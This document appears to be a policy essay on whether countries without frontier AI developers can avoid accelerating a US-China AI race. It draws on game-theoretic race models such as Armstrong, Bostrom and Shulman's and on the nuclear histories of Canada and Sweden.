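# Whether national AI strategies can avoid contributing to an international AI arms race

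## What an AI arms race is and how an outside country can affect it

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their weapons because each fears falling behind the others. An AI arms race is a similar competition over artificial intelligence, except that companies do most of the building and sell most of what they build to ordinary customers. The main contestants are the United States and China. Nearly every other country lacks the money, chips and engineers to match them. Some governments have decided not to try and have focused their national AI plans on other things, such as testing models for safety, making equipment for chip factories or getting hospitals and firms to use AI. That choice might slow the race, have no effect or even speed it up, depending largely on what the country still buys from the contestants and sells to them.

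A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that builds such models. Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. For example, a company is racing if it skips a month of safety tests because a competitor is about to release a model, but not if it hurries only to please its shareholders.

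Arms races often grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind, even if none of them wants a fight. For example, a state buys missiles to deter its neighbour, and the neighbour, now within range and unsure of the motive, buys some too. AI can easily create this dilemma because the same skill often serves both defence and attack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. The model used them to identify the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. A government that acquires such a model to protect its own networks can also use it to break into other people's, and its rivals have to plan for that.

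A middle power is a country with significant economic or diplomatic influence but no frontier AI developer. Writers differ on which countries qualify. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the G20 group of large economies minus the United States and China as shorthand in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) also includes all other middle-income countries and all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

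The Bennett School essay also attacks the phrase "arms race". It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, from which many countries can gain at once. Observers, it says, mistakenly project onto states the fight between companies for market share, which comes close to having a single winner. It also argues that the metaphor harms middle powers by making the national interest look like a matter of choosing sides. Much of this seems right, but a race does not require a single winner, only rivals who believe that coming second would be dangerous. Such rivals exist. The US National Security Strategy, as quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, holds that AI "will decide the future of military power".

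### The frontier in December 2026

The most capable AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

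Other developers, the followers, reproduce frontier abilities some months after the leader. The strongest are Chinese, and several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each follower's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

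Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the best open-weight models in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret, which suggests that followers do best on tests they can practise for. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. However, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored above GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most estimates fall between three and ten months, so China is in the race, but its companies are currently behind the leaders.

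The difference in compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, is much larger. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries, including all of Europe. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage over China at roughly sevenfold. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one and considers it the real American edge, more valuable than a research lead of a few months. That judgement matters to outside countries because a lead in chips depends on the foreign firms that help make them, whereas any competent follower can narrow a lead of a few months.

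### What the racers want to win

Leicht wrote in July 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government had decided what winning the AI race would mean. He found three competing views inside both governments, and an outside country matters differently under each.

On the military view, advanced AI decides wars, so a state should build it before others do and keep it away from foreigners. The most extreme form of this view is the hope, or fear, that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, make that idea more persuasive. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with size as predictably as many heads of frontier companies expect, but that other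 researchers are more sceptical. A state that takes the military view sees an outside country as either a trusted ally or a security risk, where smugglers resell chips and spies steal models. Leicht argues that to remain involved, the outside country must make itself indispensable and show that it is secure.

The economic view treats AI more like oil. In this view, a country wins by selling AI to the world, so export controls lose much of their appeal. An outside country is a customer that needs income to pay for AI and can hope to make deals with both sides.

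Leicht's third view lies between these. The great power sells AI less for the revenue than for what it can get in return. It offers exclusive access in exchange for resources, factories or loyalty, which shuts its rival out of the market. The outside country is therefore part of what the two powers are competing for.

American policy has at various times followed all three. The Biden administration's diffusion framework, since rescinded by the Trump administration, rationed advanced chips by country to bind allies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed at market share. In June 2026, Brookings recounts, an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government relented. Washington may therefore see a country that buys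 Chinese models as a security risk, a lost sale or a defector, depending on who is in charge of the policy.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, writing for CSIS, a Washington research centre, set out the case for restraint, in which a gap between the United States and China matters only if it grows large enough to threaten American security. In their view, nuclear deterrence already provides most of that security. A government that believed this would have little reason to race, whatever outside countries did.

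### Six ways to change the racers' incentives

How hard a developer or a government races depends on what it expects to gain by being first, how much it fears a rival getting there first, what it can afford, and what it would lose by being careful. An outside country can change these factors in six ways, and a single decision usually involves several of them. Halvia, a country invented here as an example, has twenty million people, good universities, plenty of hydropower and no frontier developer.

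If Halvia cancels its plan for a national frontier model, American and Chinese developers have one less possible rival to outrun. But they will hardly change their pace if they never expected Halvia to catch up. The costs suggest that they would seldom expect a middle power to do so. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models together, and according to CSIS, Amazon alone invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. The effect of canceling is probably slight for a single middle power, but it might not be for a group that could raise the money.

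**Demand.** Having given up its own model, Halvia licenses an American one for every ministry and school. The developer borrows against that income to build its next data centre. Wang writes that higher revenue also lets American companies hire many of the world's best AI engineers, including Chinese ones. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. Almost every country therefore adds to this demand. One country's purchases are small beside the total, but they matter more where the United States and China are competing for market share, because a contract won by one side is lost to the other.

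**Supply.** Halvia offers cheap hydropower to an American developer, and a Halvian firm sells it a rare component for cooling chips. The developer trains its next model sooner than it could have at home, and its Chinese rival falls further behind. A country can also supply capital or people. CSIS notes that MGX, an Emirati state-owned investor, is a partner in the American data-centre venture Stargate. Every engineer who emigrates to join a frontier developer strengthens it. A few suppliers control a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that they can block because so few firms or states control it. CSIS lists Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan as holders of chipmaking expertise that the United States cannot easily bring home.

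Liu and Turobov (2026) caution in *AI supply chain country report* that a country's connection to the AI supply chain, whether through its companies or its territory, does not establish government control. They divide the chain into 137 elements and distinguish where firms are headquartered from where production happens. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, while Switzerland itself hosts one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four.

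**Safety knowledge and rules.** If Halvia's state laboratory finds a cheap way to test models for dangerous behaviour and gives it to everyone, developers on both sides can be careful at a lower safety tax, which is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. Halvia's rules can also make every seller in its market bear that tax. A racer can also learn from tests how capable its rival's models are. In July 2026, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Such findings may calm or alarm a government, depending on whether it had overestimated or underestimated its rival.

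A country that follows close behind the leaders may speed up the race. If a Halvian university released an open-weight model that equaled the frontier of four months earlier, American developers would lose customers to it and bring forward their next release to win them back. Leicht said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies whose whole revenue strategy rests on exclusive models would have only those four months to sell them. His 2025 essay contains an argument for the opposite effect. If followers quickly copy whatever a leader builds, the leader gains less from keeping a model secret, and perhaps less from sprinting to build it first.

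The evidence comes from Chinese developers behind the frontier, and it shows that their progress puts pressure on the United States to respond. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were spreading through the American economy because they were cheap and performed nearly as well as frontier models. It also found that much of the apparent Chinese progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. Its first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, also reported that Chinese advances had increased the pressure on American rivals. A Halvian model would presumably cause less alarm in Washington than a Chinese one, but it would take the same customers from American companies.

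A country outside the race can influence it by sending a signal or setting an example. Halvia, for instance, could announce that it will not build superintelligence and invite its neighbours to make the same promise. If several do, each racing country has slightly less reason to fear a surprise from a third party and can expect slightly more embarrassment if it refuses to discuss limits. The weakness is that observers discount a promise not to build something the country could never have built. Leicht makes a stronger version of the argument, that great powers watch how middle powers react because a strategy that drives partners towards the rival defeats itself.

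### Whether outsiders are too small to matter

Many commentators think outside countries have very little influence. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, contends that private firms, not states of any size, are writing the rules. Even assets that look like leverage may not provide any. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, warns that Europe will become captive to American frontier developers if it ties its industry to them.

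By contrast, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering around $10 million in funding, argues that middle powers have important roles in the chip supply chain and the data-centre boom, as independent evaluators of models, as neutral parties who could verify an agreement between the great powers, and as sources of talent. It also argues that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democracies shapes it.

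Some of this dispute mixes two questions, how middle powers themselves will fare and how they affect the race. Most advice to middle powers is about the first. For example, Chatham House recommends that they concentrate on one or two specialist niches and trade what they make there for guaranteed access to advanced models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) urges them to compete at putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies. A country could follow both recommendations and prosper, while leaving the racers with better components and more revenue.

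The sceptics' case is strongest where a country would have to refuse to supply something. Refusal works only if the racers cannot replace what the country supplies and its government is free to withhold it. The second condition often fails. According to Brookings, American export rules cover even some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. But a country can speed up a race without any leverage, just by continuing to sell and buy. Its smallness and dependence are therefore reasons to doubt that it can slow the racers, but much weaker reasons to think it has no effect on their speed.

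## What formal models predict when a competitor withdraws

Modellers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to study how much the remaining developers would change course if a country like Halvia gave up its frontier model. They write down what each competitor wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. These models can show which facts determine whether a withdrawal matters at all, but they cannot forecast how much safer the AI race would become, because nobody has measured the quantities in them for the real race.

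### Counting the teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Skipping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point, so the larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

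A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so in the equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team consider lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), which comes to se. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, because its AI is then more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

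se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

The number of teams changes only the harm a team expects from its own carelessness. In a crowded race, a team seldom wins and so seldom suffers that harm, but it gains as much as ever from a little extra speed.

When μ and e are both 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If two leave, the remaining three choose 0.33. If one more leaves, the last two choose 0.5. On these numbers, withdrawal looks like a powerful way to make a race safer, and the last departure helps most.

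But every team that left had a real chance of winning, whereas Halvia has none, so its withdrawal need not make the others safer. If we add 10 to the capabilities of the two remaining teams, so that they lie between 10 and 11, both teams still choose a safety level of 0.5, because only differences between scores matter. Now suppose Halvia joins them with a capability of 2. It scores 2 with no precautions, while the weakest possible leader scores 9 even with every precaution. Each leader therefore still wins half the time, and cutting its safety by ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Both choose 0.5 whether Halvia stays or leaves. Counting Halvia as an ordinary third team would have predicted a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 when it left.

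So n is the number of teams that the leaders think could win. If the leaders had wrongly believed Halvia was their equal, a public and believable withdrawal would make them more careful. That is a reason for a country to correct inflated claims about its own AI programme.

### What the teams know about each other

The most surprising result in the paper concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when teams are ignorant of every capability, including their own. With μ and e at 1, knowing one's own capability and knowing everyone's happen to give the same risk:

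| Teams able to win | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | Risk if teams know their own capability, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

If every capability is public, only the capability gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, whereas standing aside gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up stands aside as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With three teams whose capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2. If the weakest team withdraws, it stays at 0.2. If the runner-up withdraws instead, the gap widens to 0.6 and the leader's safety rises to 0.6.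 A country in third place can therefore be fairly capable and still make no difference by withdrawing.

In one version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk if skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. This is because the weak teams take the risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. The case is narrow, but it shows that fewer competitors do not always make a race safer.

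In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its two-state version, a quantity m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose performance is one point behind wins about 27% of the time when m is 1, but only about 0.25% of the time when m is 6. Because luck gives a trailing state some chance of winning, its withdrawal has some effect. Luck also makes the race safer, since cutting corners improves a state's chances less when the outcome is partly random. A laggard's withdrawal therefore matters most in the races that are least dangerous to begin with. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a frontrunner and a laggard, cutting corners also helps less when the outcome is more uncertain. If two equal rivals would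 otherwise pause, one that races with safety at 0.85 raises its chance of winning to 73% when the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.15, and to 95% when it is 0.05.

Luck also changes the finding on information. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races it is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. When countries test other people's AI models, a report of a wide gap should therefore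 calm a government, but a report of a gap of a few weeks may alarm it if a few weeks could decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, then under complete enmity, states that do not know their capabilities choose half as much safety as before, unless they were already at the maximum, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own precautions. This creates an exception to the result for Halvia. A country that cannot win may still build something that escapes its control or that criminals steal, and in that case its withdrawal removes that danger even though the leaders carry on as before.

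### A rival that is behind but not beaten

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a wider lead can reduce safety, whereas in the public version of Armstrong's race it always increases safety. In the paper's model, two states learn about a dangerous technology in steps. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or deploy what it has. If it deploys the most powerful version it can build, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. For each state, a disaster is worse than losing.

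A laggard waits if it has no realistic chance of winning or would not much mind losing. It is dangerous when it is hostile to its rival and its technology is just good enough to win if it takes a big risk now. If it caught up, it would take less risk, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

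*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this account of the trailing side. People played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. How volunteers play a game is weak evidence of how governments would act, but the result counts against the idea that the trailing side simply gives up.

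Most middle powers are not dangerous laggards. Stafford and colleagues remark that Britain, for example, would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon. In their model, a friendly country that is far behind does not take that gamble, so its withdrawal would not prevent one. They found the same pattern in a version with three states. At moderate levels of hostility, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie, so even a real contender's withdrawal could raise or lower the risk.

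What an abstaining country continues to sell may matter more. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If Halvia's cooling components lift the leader to 1.0, its safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3 under the formula for public capabilities. If they lift the runner-up to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. Stafford and colleagues would warn that the first sale could leave a hostile runner-up just desperate enough to gamble. The disagreement is about whether the side that is behind still has a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues considered whether middle powers should deliberately widen or narrow the gap between the great powers, and advised caution. They thought it might be better to reduce the hostility or to dissuade both sides from deploying.

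Sharing safety knowledge can also increase the risk of disaster. In one numerical example, with enmity set at 0.3, both states always deploy their riskiest version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may hold back, and above 20% the leader may as well. Suppose Halvia's laboratory publishes a technique that cuts this chance from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is safer, but both states now deploy, so the overall risk can rise. A technique that cut the chance to 2% would reduce the overall risk, as would a modest improvement between bitter enemies who were going to deploy anyway. The percentages depend on the other numbers in the example, but the mechanism is similar to drivers going faster when they have better brakes.

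Withdrawal can also be part of a bargain. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it, but if the prize for leading is large, this works only when the gap between the two is within certain limits. A leader would presumably offer little for the withdrawal of a country it had never seen as a threat.

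### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Other models are used to study whether two rivals could both hold back, rather than how the number of teams matters. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country can choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that finishes first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

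Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does and both prefer to be careful. For example, let A be 100, B 20 and x 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 20. One country's payoffs are then:

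| Choices | Catastrophe cost of 10 | Catastrophe cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is careful | 70 | 50 |
| It is careful, its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, a country gains by accelerating alone, since 70 is more than 60. With a cost of 30, it loses by accelerating alone. In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too.

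Halvia is not a player in this game, so its abstention has no direct effect, but it can still change the payoffs. Suppose it and many other countries promised to divide their AI contracts between American and Chinese suppliers whichever side was ahead. That would raise B, the payoff for coming second. If B rose from 20 to 70, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 7.5, below even the smaller loss from catastrophe, and the dilemma would become a coordination game. No single middle power buys enough to raise B that much. If countries all buy from whichever side leads, they widen the difference between A and B and so increase the gain from accelerating alone.

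Safety research has an ambiguous effect here too. A tool that makes hasty development less dangerous lowers c and may tempt governments to accelerate again, while evidence that hasty development is more dangerous than governments had assumed raises their estimate of c. Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize this shared perception of danger and ways for each side to verify the other's actions.

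In a version of the model where the race lasts many rounds and AI brings in money along the way, holding back is easier if careful development earns more per round than abandoning restraint does. If a catastrophe costs 10 and the race has a 10% chance of ending each round, careful development has to earn only about 1.1 more per round. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Buyers who pay extra for well-tested models could therefore help slow a long race, but they would have much less influence on one that both sides expected to end soon.

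Other writers think the situation is a coordination game from the start, usually calling it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs that motivate a race for superintelligence, which are that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It argues that winning would then be worth little, because a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished, a failure of control would threaten the country that built it, and the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

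In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it deceives gets 0. A government should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they say that verification can be far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%. They also describe a case where racing is rational, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If an outside country could credibly bring that 20% below 10%, for instance as a neutral inspector of data centres, the United States would choose to hold back.

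*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, assuming a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be. In the RAND model it does, because somebody is certain to build the technology and the only question is who.

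Fear of losing still affects how much trust a pause requires. With the essay's payoffs, where winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and a 20% chance of catastrophe, a government should pause only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing were worth 0, perhaps because outside countries had guaranteed the loser trade and access to AI, the threshold would fall to 29%.

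Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also conclude that AI competition is a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They point out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and that both great powers gain from trade and from avoiding accidents. They think medium-sized powers with their own niches, such as Saudi energy or Indian engineers, could add bargaining power for shared rules. Their argument is weaker than Katzke and Futerman's because two countries that can share a model still cannot both use the same chip or both hold a military lead. Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how much governments value chips and a military lead relative to the gains from cooperation.

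If the leaders are in a stag hunt, a trailing country's promise not to build can help make a pause possible, even though it makes no difference during the race. Halvia can't catch up while the leaders keep moving. But if they stopped for three years, a country three years behind could catch up, and each leader would have to worry about that before agreeing to stop. Halvia's promise would therefore have to be verifiable, and every other country that could catch up during the pause would have to make the same promise.

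### When the players are companies

Armstrong and colleagues modeled competing teams, but most later models treat countries as the players, and Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that governments steer their firms. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, again takes the United States and China as the two main actors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that private firms and smaller states may also be in the race. It claims that its central result would still hold if they were included, but leaves the full analysis for later work.

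The difference matters a great deal when a country withdraws. Suppose five developers could win, three American and two Chinese, μ and e are both 1, and no developer knows its own capability or anyone else's. If Halvia, which has none of the five, withdraws, safety stays at 0.2. If one American company stops, safety rises to 0.25, and if the US government stops all three, it rises to 0.5. If the US government instead merges the three into one project, safety rises to 0.33 even though no country has withdrawn. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

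On Epoch AI's index, the two highest scores belong to American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If those scores measured capability, capabilities were public, and every developer disliked losing to every other equally, even a Chinese withdrawal would leave the leader's safety unchanged, because only the gap between the top two matters. The assumption of equal dislike is weak, since a company may strongly dislike losing revenue to a domestic competitor while its government cares only about the foreign one. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but do not develop it. China's position matters more than it would under equal dislike if governments set the pace, but if companies set it, national strategies matter less, including those of the great powers.

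The size of the prize is also uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If this is right, the second country gets nearly as much as the first, and the RAND condition for a prisoner's dilemma becomes hard to meet. But governments act on what they believe about the prize, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

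In Armstrong's race, capability is assigned by chance and nobody can buy it, so suppliers, customers and investors have no role. For outside countries, this is the model's most important omission. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes these groups in a diagram of causes and effects, but does not estimate the size of the effects. In the diagram, a nation's AI grows until it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers, and it can grow for longer if it draws on foreign supplies. On that account, if Halvia cancels its own model but its engineers and electricity go to a frontier developer, the race has as many serious competitors as before, and one of them is stronger.

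## Countries that stood back from earlier arms races

Canada built no nuclear weapons of its own, but for two decades it sold uranium to countries that did. Sweden came within a few years of building a bomb and then stopped. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own programme. Historians know how these decisions turned out, but it is too early to know that about any national AI strategy. A country that stands back can influence the leading rivals, neighbours that might have followed it into the race, and later treaties, but in these cases the effect on the rivals was the weakest.

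### Canada built no bomb but supplied those who did

Canada joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, on August 17, 1942, when its government agreed to house a British nuclear laboratory. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012), a refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, processed uranium ore from Canada, the United States and the Congo. A plant in British Columbia made heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. In September 1945, a small reactor at Chalk River became the first outside the United States to sustain a chain reaction.

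Canada could probably have built an atomic bomb. Time's *The Dominion* reported that C. D. Howe, the minister responsible, told Parliament soon after the war that Canadian weapons staff could make one from Canadian material, but that he doubted they would. Howe also made clear that Canadian atomic research would be for civilian uses only. Time presumed that Canada's partners would do the military research.

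Canada then relied on those partners' weapons. Colbourn and Sayle, in *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?*, describe American bombers using Canadian bases, Canadian forces carrying atomic arms for part of the Cold War, and Canadian officials helping to develop Western nuclear strategy. By 1961, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*, the cabinet was split over accepting American warheads, a step that was hard to reconcile with Canada's public objection to the spread of nuclear weapons.

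Canadian companies sold uranium for weapons until 1965. Between 1959 and 1964, Canada also sent the United States used reactor fuel containing about 252 kg of plutonium, which an American plant blended into the weapons programme's stocks. By weight, that is enough for about forty bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Science for Peace, a Canadian peace group, estimates that 20,000 American and British bombs had been made mainly with Canadian uranium by 1965. That may overstate the Canadian share, since the Americans had other sources of ore, but the contribution was clearly large.

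Neither the commission nor Colbourn and Sayle mention any Soviet reaction to Canada's decision not to build a bomb, and a reaction seems unlikely. Soviet planners already faced American bombers that could use Canadian airfields, and a few Canadian bombs would have added little to the threat. By the time the government limited nuclear exports to peaceful purposes in 1965, American military demand for uranium had been slowing for six years, so the limit mattered less than it would have earlier.

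Canada's exports also helped India carry out its first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

### Sweden stopped within a few years of a bomb

A couple of weeks after the atomic bombings of Japan, Swedish military leaders asked the country's defence research agency to study the new weapon. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the agency and a government-controlled energy company agreed in 1949 to design civilian reactors that could also produce plutonium for weapons. By 1955 the agency considered a bomb feasible. Its scientists planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, and Sweden's commander-in-chief wanted them mainly for use against an invasion.

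Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured building a nuclear bomb, but the plan divided his party. In 1956 he persuaded the party's board to postpone a decision. He argued, among other things, that a Swedish bomb would complicate American and Soviet disarmament talks and probably lead other countries to build their own. From 1958 parliament paid only for "protection research", officially the study of how to survive a nuclear attack, but the defence research agency used it as cover to continue studying weapon design.

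On August 19, 1968, Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Sweden still lacked a plant to separate plutonium, a supply of heavy water and a finished system for delivering bombs. Even so, *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) concludes that the country could have produced weapons within a few years.

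Several pressures had built up against Sweden's nuclear weapons programme. Public support fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965. The other services feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter. The United States also cut the price of enriched uranium, which made Sweden's dual-purpose reactors look too expensive. Buyers had to promise not to use the uranium for bombs, and the used fuel from the type of reactor it suited was a poor source of weapons material.

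In 1960 an American policy document held that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. But Swedish commanders noticed a change in American attitudes and took it to mean that American nuclear weapons now protected them, which made it easier to go without a Swedish bomb. So neutral Sweden, like Canada, stood back partly because it believed it could rely on a country that was in the arms race.

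There is no sign that either superpower built fewer weapons because of Sweden's restraint. A hundred Swedish bombs would have added little to the tens of thousands that already existed. American officials worried more that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden built a bomb, many other countries would follow. The evidence that Swedish restraint prevented this is thin, because imitation that never happened leaves no record. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (September 1961) listed Sweden and India among the countries that might have an operational weapon before 1971. Sweden stopped, but India went ahead after that date. In June 1963, when Sweden had not yet decided, American analysts already expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, according to the Wilson Center, so they evidently did not think the outcome depended entirely on Sweden.

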